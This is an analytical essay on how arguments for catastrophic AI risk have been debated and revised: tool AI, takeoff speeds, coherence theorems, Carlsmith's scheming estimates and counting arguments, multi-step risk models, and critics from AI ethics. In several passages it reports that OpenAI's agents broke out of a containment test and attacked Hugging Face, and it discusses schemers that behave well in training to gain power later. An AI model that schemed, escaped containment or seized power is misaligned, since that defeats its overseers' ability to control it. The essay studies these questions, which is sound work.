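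By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, mainly because of what he had learned about why so few experts shared the Institute's concern (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*). In 2012 he had assumed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that after moving to San Francisco in 2013 he got to know people who worked on machine learning, and gathered that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason for dismissing the risk. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but at least one leading researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky saw none of the book's critics in AI use his tool argument.

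Some of these reasons are better than others. If AI researchers had barely considered the subject, their failure to mention tools is weak evidence about whether tools would work. Karnofsky's technical reason was better. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, so it may produce an agent more easily than a tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, makes it hard to see how a system reached its answer, so the transparent display he had imagined might be impossible. He also deferred to effective altruists, writing that he had come to trust them more and was therefore readier to believe arguments associated with them.

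The dispute ended when Karnofsky, the critic, conceded. His new view was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is now the field's largest donor. The Institute changed too. Karnofsky had complained of poor management, including the theft of $118,803 in a year when the budget was $541,080, and he later said that the management had improved. His pessimism about Friendly AI is now close to MIRI's own position, that nobody should build superintelligent machines because nobody knows how to make them safe.

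For some years chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's 2012 forecast, because they could discuss almost anything but did nothing until someone typed a question. In 2023 a defender of the Institute's view said they would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems five years later still could not take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to prevent it. Systems could take such actions in less than five years. AI companies now sell agents, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Tools may still be possible, but companies did not make them the default. Karnofsky had considered in 2012 that people might build agents in a race for power. His reply, that such people would hardly stop to apply the Institute's theory, has held up better than his forecast.

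### Would AI improve itself suddenly?

Karnofsky also doubted that there would be an abrupt jump to AGI. Robin Hanson, an economist, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a 2011 live debate. "Foom" is their word for an AI system that improves its own design, uses its new abilities to improve it again, and soon outgrows the rest of the world.

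Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that seeks investment to improve its own tools and plans to keep improving them in secret until it can take over the world. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s used its own computer tools to build better ones. The team showed the public the first computer mouse and an early form of the web, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

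Hanson thought that a mind, like a city, is powerful because of everything in it. He compared building a clever program in a basement to building a better-planned New York in the desert, which would attract few New Yorkers. He expected the program to remain far behind a world full of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, yet people outperform them in every branch of science. He argued that a small change in design had been enough to put humans far ahead of every other species, and guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, not a thousand. Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that someone should work on the danger, but disputed how probable it was.

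Language models have since supported parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. They acquired their knowledge from an enormous stock of human writing, much as Hanson said a machine would have to, and building them took the resources of rich companies, not a project in a basement. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Language models succeeded with a fairly simple design that learned for itself, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had become general sooner than the view he had defended against Hanson would suggest.

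Inside the field, Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change in 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents his dispute with Yudkowsky as a continuation of Hanson's. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI system able to transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that does nearly as much, because it would be profitable. AGI would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. Yudkowsky replied that some abilities come in jumps, as they did in humans.

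A common definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At today's rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. The definition may also miss slow progress in AI, because it measures only economic output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a small part of the economy, and then come to dominate it, causing output to jump.

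In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they differed, and settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI did win gold, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. This is a modest update based on a mathematics test, and it doesn't show that a machine will improve itself in isolation.

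By 2023 the gap between the two schools had narrowed. Tom Davidson modelled a gradual takeoff for Open Philanthropy, and expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman systems within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts about a year between AI that outperforms the best programmers and superintelligence.

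In 2026, people in the field usually picture large companies automating more and more of their own research. They disagree about how much this will speed up progress, and whether a shortage of computing power will slow it down again. Few still defend the older scenario of a single computer in a basement improving itself. Researchers repaired the argument for catastrophic risk by conceding that scenario, but they still fear a catastrophe. Christiano won the debate over that scenario, yet in September 2026 he warned of a loss of control in the very near term.

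### Must a rational machine maximise something?

The Institute had assumed that an AGI would have a utility function, and its supporters often justified this with mathematics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the person will choose as if to maximise

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are possible outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the person's utility function. One of the conditions is transitivity. Suppose that someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each exchange. A trader can swap her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less.

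People in the field concluded from this that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, because it would not let itself be exploited. They reasoned that it would therefore pursue a goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to seek power.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah accepted the mathematics of these arguments but rejected the conclusion, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and call the complete history of its twitching h*. Let u(h) be 1 if h is h*, and 0 for every other history. The robot maximises this function perfectly and threatens nobody. We therefore learn nothing about what an AI system will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

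Defenders of the coherence argument conceded Shah's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says he missed an important connection. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, proposed a weaker claim, that systems with inconsistent preferences lose out by their own standards and so face pressure to become more consistent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from the same research project, AI Impacts, states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and credits Shah. Others said Yudkowsky had only meant that if a system does pursue goals, expected utility is the right way to describe it. If so, the theorem gives no reason to expect a system to have goals.

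In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the claim that any system that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative. He argued that no theorem establishes this, because the theorems people cite assume completeness, meaning that for any two options the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

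People's preferences often have gaps. A student may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law salary were slightly lower. She isn't indifferent, because then the lower salary would make her prefer music. A critic could say she is exploitable, since she might swap the law job for the music job and then the music job for the worse-paid law job. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Nobody can then exploit her, even though no utility function represents her preferences.

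Some readers replied that the cited theorems are real and the title is misleading. They use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that a system which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2024), gives a small example for a world where the result of each action is certain. It covers only values over the final state of that world, which rules out Shah's trick of valuing one entire history. It therefore has to assume that the system cares about how things end, which Shah would want someone to prove. Thornley later turned his objection into a proposal for AI systems that never resist being switched off, because they have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later.

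The objection succeeded against the old argument, and researchers replaced that argument with one that relies less on theorems and more on how companies actually train AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, one defender argued that reinforcement learning grades a system on outcomes, so training removes behaviour such as going round in circles or twitching forever. A sympathetic critic replied that this argument is valid but adds a premise that earlier versions had left out. Shah has moved in the same direction. He used to doubt that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning would lead to AGI, and when he came to think it more likely, he also came to expect more goal-directed systems.

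### Counting the ways to scheme

Training may produce systems with goals, but it is unclear which goals. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely a system would be to behave well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance at about 25% if people used ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems capable of this strategy.

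One of Carlsmith's reasons was a counting argument. A system will behave well if it wants what its trainers want, but also if it wants something else, such as to make paperclips or prove theorems for ever, and realises that good behaviour now will give it a better chance of getting it later. If one goal is the intended one, 99 others would lead to scheming, and all 100 are equally likely, then the chance of a schemer is 99%. Carlsmith did not endorse this strict version and preferred what he called a hazy one. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a specific reason to think that training avoids them.

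Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main point was that the same reasoning gives an absurd result elsewhere. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into ten categories and must now label 100 new pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. If every labelling that fits the pictures it was trained on were equally likely, the network would get about 10 of the new ones right, no better than guessing. Good networks often get more than 90 right. Training evidently does not pick at random among everything that fits, so we can't infer how likely a schemer is from the number of possible schemers.

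Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive systems was one of Belrose and Pope's targets, replied that they should have counted the internal programs a network could learn, giving more weight to simpler ones. A simple rule for recognising cats then outweighs the many complicated rules that get new pictures wrong, so this method predicts that networks will generalise. It also leaves open the possibility that a schemer's program is simple. Belrose and Pope doubted that it would be, because they did not think networks contain a separate "goal" that training could fill in with almost anything.

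Belrose and Pope refuted the version with equal weights, and Hubinger's reply saves the approach only by using different weights. Nobody can calculate those weights for a real network, so his version can't produce a probability either. The hazy argument is still a reason not to assume that scheming is impossible, but anyone whose 25% estimate depended on the counting argument should have lowered it. Most of the debate has since moved to experiments on deceptive models.

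### Carlsmith's six steps

In an earlier report, from 2021, Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI as a whole. He divided one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the previous steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at powerful kinds of work | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
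| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Halving any one factor halves the result. Someone who accepts everything except the third step, and gives it 20%, gets about 2.6%. Small changes in the same direction also add up quickly. If the first five factors are 0.75, 0.92, 0.46, 0.75 and 0.46, which few people would find very different, the result is 10%.

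Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the report, in which several reviewers gave their own probabilities, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Dividing the argument into steps helped readers see where they disagreed, but it did not lead them to agree.

Soares and Yudkowsky object to the method of multiplying the probabilities of many steps. They think it tends to give numbers that are too low, because people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The fifth step has to be judged in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it. People in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than we are, so someone who pictures today's world instead will give too low a figure. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015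 listed six hurdles to Donald Trump's nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump cleared all six, because whatever got him over one hurdle also helped with the next.

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps also covers only the route those steps describe. Carlsmith left out deliberate misuse and wars, so his 5% was not an estimate of the risk from every AI catastrophe. Soares argues instead that safety needs many things to go right, and multiplying their probabilities can bias an estimate of the risk upwards just as easily.

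In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note in the report's abstract which steps had changed. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he wrote that the new language models had made him feel more worried, although he had long expected such systems. He saw this as a warning sign, since a consistent forecaster would have already allowed for them. Part of the field's rise in concern since ChatGPT may likewise be late recognition of what its members claimed to expect.

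### Paying for objections

Two funders offered money for objections. The FTX Future Fund announced its prize in September 2022 and published the estimates it wanted people to change. It put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. An entry that moved this below 7% or above 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. This was an unusually good test because the fund had said in advance what would count as changing its mind, but it collapsed before anyone won.

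Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six essays. All six gave reasons to expect AGI later or to fear it less.

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize of $50,000. They argued that people who expected AI to make them either rich or dead would save less, which would push up interest rates, and that rates were too low for investors to believe in either.
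- Quintin Pope won the other first prize. He disputed the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI system's abilities would suddenly outrun its training in good behaviour.
- The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past events.
- The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, for an argument that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates. Bates spread the uncertainty over each step of models like Carlsmith's and found that most of the risk lies in a minority of possible worlds where almost every step goes badly.

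Open Philanthropy rewarded its critics, which a closed community would be unlikely to do. But its rules did not require a winner to change anyone's estimate, and an essay could qualify by clarifying an idea or finding a crux. The announcement said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that a different panel might reasonably have picked others. It reported no change in the panel's probabilities. Open Philanthropy has greatly increased its spending on catastrophic risks since then. That doesn't prove the essays had no effect, because AI has also changed so much, but an outsider can't tell whether they had one, which the Future Fund's design would have shown.

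### The field reviews its most alarming book

The September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prompted other safety researchers to say publicly which parts of the original case they still accepted. The book argues that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue aims persistently, and that those aims will not be the intended ones. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. The book contains little about theorems or about a small group building a powerful AI in a basement.

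Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, liked most of the book and agreed that the danger is serious, but he was less sure of the claim in the title. He would expect disaster if someone built a superintelligence with today's knowledge, but he thinks people will probably know more by the time they can build one, partly because weaker AI systems will help them. The philosopher Will MacAskill was much more critical. He argued that the book treats imperfect alignment as equivalent to catastrophic misalignment, relies heavily on an analogy with evolution even though developers can inspect and retrain their systems, and assumes a sudden jump in AI ability.

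Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, accused MIRI of replacing its arguments. In her reading, MIRI's old case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion, while the new book barely defends one but still concludes that humanity will get only one attempt at the problem. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the book's case doesn't need an explosion. He argued that however gradually AI improves, at some point it will first be able to defeat humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems will not have been tested in that situation.

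Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the last step, but it does make that step smaller. Researchers who can study a system almost as capable as the dangerous one have a better chance of getting the next one right than researchers who go straight from a harmless program to a superintelligence. Without a sudden jump, MIRI's estimate of the risk should therefore have fallen, unless its researchers learned something equally bad in the meantime. The reviews of the book show how far the rest of the field has moved from MIRI. Most of the safety researchers who criticised the book accept a risk of several per cent or more but reject its near-certainty.

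### Better reasons, or a fixed conclusion?

Tom Adamczewski described the pattern in a 2019 essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Bostrom's book had based its argument on the alignment problem combined with a sudden jump in capability. Some people stopped believing in the jump but still gave AI the same priority. Adamczewski noted that they had published much less in defence of their newer arguments, so outsiders could not examine them as closely.

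Replacing an argument is not a fault in itself. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, although he was wrong about the cause. In the 1960s, geologists accepted that continents move when measurements of the sea floor supplied new evidence. A replacement should be judged by whether it rests on new evidence that could have turned out otherwise, or whether people looked for it only because the old argument had failed.

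The difference can be large. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, partly because of an argument that tripled her odds. If the argument fails, she should go back to 1 to 9, or 10%. If she then finds a new argument that is three times as likely to be available if the risk is real than if it isn't, she can return to 25%. But a motivated community may find a plausible argument most of the time in either case. If the chances are 80% when the risk is real and 60% when it isn't, the new argument multiplies her odds by only 1.33, and she should end up at about 13%.

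The field does fairly well on this test in its response to the objections about tools and utility functions. The present case for goal-directed AI depends on what companies choose to build and how they train it. If chatbots had remained passive for another ten years, that case would have lost a premise. The field does less well on scheming, because defenders saved the counting argument by using weights that nobody can measure.

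The charge that researchers never change their conclusions is also too strong. Most safety researchers who answered the 2020 survey's question about a quick takeover by a single system had come to think it less likely, and the field's typical estimates of catastrophic risk are far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky, who has stayed closest to the original case. Some of these researchers may never have shared his certainty, so the comparison doesn't prove that they lowered their estimates because arguments failed. Testing that would require knowing how much each argument had contributed to their estimates before critics attacked it, and researchers seldom write that down. Carlsmith did, so a reader who thinks his third step is only half as likely as he does can halve his overall estimate of 5%.

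## How have critics of the field's focus been received?

Some critics of AI safety object to the field's choice of subject rather than to a particular step in the argument for catastrophic risk. Safety researchers have answered them in essays and debates but seldom in research papers. The field has taken up some of these critics' topics while keeping its own priorities.

### The case from present harms

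Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), one of the best-known papers in AI ethics. They described a language model as a system that puts likely words together without reference to their meaning. They warned that such models use a great deal of energy, repeat prejudices found on the web, and write so fluently that readers mistake the output for understanding.

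In March 2023, the open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems cited this paper in support. The paper's four authors replied within days that the letter drew readers' attention to imaginary dangers. In their view, the harm comes from companies exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content, but wanted regulators to focus on making companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

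Gebru went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which she wrote with the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which advocates enhancing people through technology), and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that eugenic prejudices persist in the effort to build AGI. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe because, unlike an ordinary product, it has no defined use to test it against. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

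Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people with very different views. An idea's origins also don't show that it is false, and Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI by another route. The engineering argument is harder to dismiss. MIRI, which also thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe, would accept much of it. But Gebru and Torres treat AGI as a fantasy whose pursuit by companies does harm, whereas MIRI expects the companies to succeed.

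Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics are often too general to help someone who has to change how a model is trained. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The request for detail is reasonable, but engineers who make it assume that the remedy lies in the model. If a company underpays people to label violent images, no change to the model will help those workers.

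### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the field's view of how technology changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread particularly slowly in work where mistakes can kill people.

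They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a paperclip maximiser could do enormous damage only if people had given it control of vast resources. They doubt that anyone would do so before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. They don't claim to have ruled out a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but they consider it too speculative to determine policy. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences, than restrict advanced AI to a few trusted companies. In their view, such a restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies making no mistakes.

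*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and colleagues from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Its more important objection is that a company using AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt anything, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a rapid rise in capability.

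In November 2025 the two sides published a joint text in *Asterisk* on where they agreed. Both thought that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that it may not arrive this decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should disclose more, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

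Neither side had to concede much to sign this statement, because someone who expects strong AGI in three years and someone who expects it in thirty can both accept a claim about what would happen if it came soon. But the exchange did produce a list of policies that people who expect very different futures can support, something the forecasting studies had not attempted.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies could keep AI systems under control with familiar methods, such as limiting what a system can reach, even if its aims were imperfect. OpenAI's agents got out of a test that was supposed to contain them. A defender of the normal-technology view can plausibly call this a familiar kind of security failure that better engineering would prevent. But the view also depends on companies being cautious about the powers they give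 to unproven systems, and the attack is evidence that they are less cautious than it assumes.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that attention to extinction takes talent, money and public concern away from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised people. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the danger is only hypothetical, but it doesn't address the claim that attention is limited, which researchers can test.

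Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

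Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

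| Rating of immediate harms | Change in first test | p | Change in June repeat | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | under 0.01 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | 0.37 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | 0.051 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June experiment was larger but included no Britons, so nobody has retested the result among Britons, who made up half of the May sample. Otherwise, the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms or had no clear effect.

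In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". He added that Hoes could hardly have been biased in the field's favour, since she had mocked existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. He is right about the bias but overstates what the experiments show. Participants can rate every danger highly, but a funder can't spend the same dollar on two of them. The experiments also measured opinion just after one brief exposure to headlines, not after years of news coverage.

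The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result is evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Testing this would require knowing what funders and legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. For example, the biggest donors to AI safety came to AI through their concern about catastrophic risks, so it is doubtful they would otherwise have funded research on biased lending.

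American policy offers evidence for both sides. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which stressed independent audits and protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and very costly damage. A model could meet either standard of safety and fail the other. The contrast suggests that attention shifted towards catastrophe, though President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and jobs as well as biosecurity. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that he signed several laws against deepfakes, so in that case at least, the campaign against catastrophic risk did not prevent action on a present harm.

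### How separate are the two fields?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other's work. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints. They used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined ideas from both. Of the 3,536 papers with an available text, 95.4% scored low on both measures. The table shows how the remaining 163 treated the other field.

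| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confront it and reject its approach | 26 | 6 |
| Include its concerns without discussing its positions | 24 | 48 |
| Discuss its positions and combine ideas from both | 21 | 38 |

Ethics researchers were over four times as likely to attack AI safety as safety researchers were to attack AI ethics. Safety researchers were more likely to combine ideas from both fields, but also more likely to add ethical concerns to a paper without engaging with what ethics researchers say about them. About 40% of safety papers mentioned AI ethics, and 25% of ethics papers mentioned AI safety.

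Most safety papers don't reply to these critics, but the 95.4% figure exaggerates how far researchers in these fields ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores only show whether a discussion is missing. Researchers trying to make image recognition cope with noise have no obvious reason to discuss unfair lending. The sample also leaves out forums, where safety researchers do much of their debating.

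The scoring was also uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

Papers that combine AI safety and AI ethics often deal with human values. About a third of the papers that seriously discussed the other field dealt with moral reasoning or with teaching AI systems what people want. Safety researchers supply methods for training a model on human preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences to use. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the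 other field.

One objection in the confrontational papers is that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it does. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that many systems in use failed at basic tasks, and that critics and regulators too readily assumed that these systems worked. Their argument was a useful correction and still applies to many products, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss fears of losing control now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

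In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, yet 51% of authors had published on both. The percentages they report for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with each other if only two groups are counted, so they seem to have either left out the collaborations of these mixed authors or assigned each author to one field. If they left these authors out, safety specialists made up 55% of the remaining authors, about twice their share of the whole network, so their tendency to work with one another is less striking.

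Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

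### What the field took up

The critics may have influenced the field even where nobody replied to them, and one possible sign is a broader definition of safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the most common concern was noisy or unusual data. Papers on existential risk fell into the rarest category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting the field as a project against extinction drives away researchers who care about other dangers, and leads people who doubt the extinction argument to oppose safety measures in general.

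Their review shows that a broad definition is possible, but it doesn't show that the people critics had in mind have adopted one. Their search terms included "robust", which brings in ordinary engineering papers, and they left out forums and most preprints. The search also ended in November 2023, too early to show much effect from that year's arguments.

Official definitions of AI safety have varied in whether they include harms such as bias. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy and the environment, so Roytburg and Miller's complaint that it largely neglected bias is too strong. The 2026 edition dropped those sections and concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or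 freedom of speech.

Research agendas have widened, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to critics. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This resembles the ethics researchers' concern with concentrated power. But the 2020 survey of safety researchers, which came before most of the public criticism, already included a gradual loss of influence among its five scenarios.

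The clearest institutional response is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in 2025 to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the association's 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another said that the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller note that the association's call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

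The survey suggests that researchers who attend such a conference disagree more about methods than about dangers. Technical, social and governance researchers gave similar ratings to the severity of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions. But technical researchers thought less of studies that involve people, and collaborated less with other disciplines. Cost may be part of the reason. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI. People who refuse to mix with the other field probably did not attend, so the true divide is likely wider.

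Hiring shows little sign of change. Bo and colleagues say safety fellowships still reflect the field's preference for technical methods, and recommend adding places for research with human participants. One interviewee who reviews grant applications has seen funders become more open to social research. Another, a doctoral student with a technical adviser, described working social questions into a thesis while still making it look like ordinary AI research.

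None of the critics discussed here appears to have withdrawn their main objection. Bender restated hers in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to change the world slowly. Margaret Mitchell has come closest to the safety researchers' position. In 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as they give agents more control. Many safety researchers would agree, but Mitchell and her colleagues reached that conclusion by examining agents that companies had begun to sell, and their argument doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

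## Do alignment methods lose support when the evidence turns against them?

AI safety researchers have dropped disappointing alignment methods, usually after their own work on them failed and seldom because of a critic's essay. The main exception is RLHF, which some of its inventors say will not work on systems much more capable than people. AI companies still use versions of it, partly because it improves their products.

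### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't give each one a meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, a pattern across the whole list. Any piece of text involves only a few of these concepts, so the patterns seldom interfere with one another.

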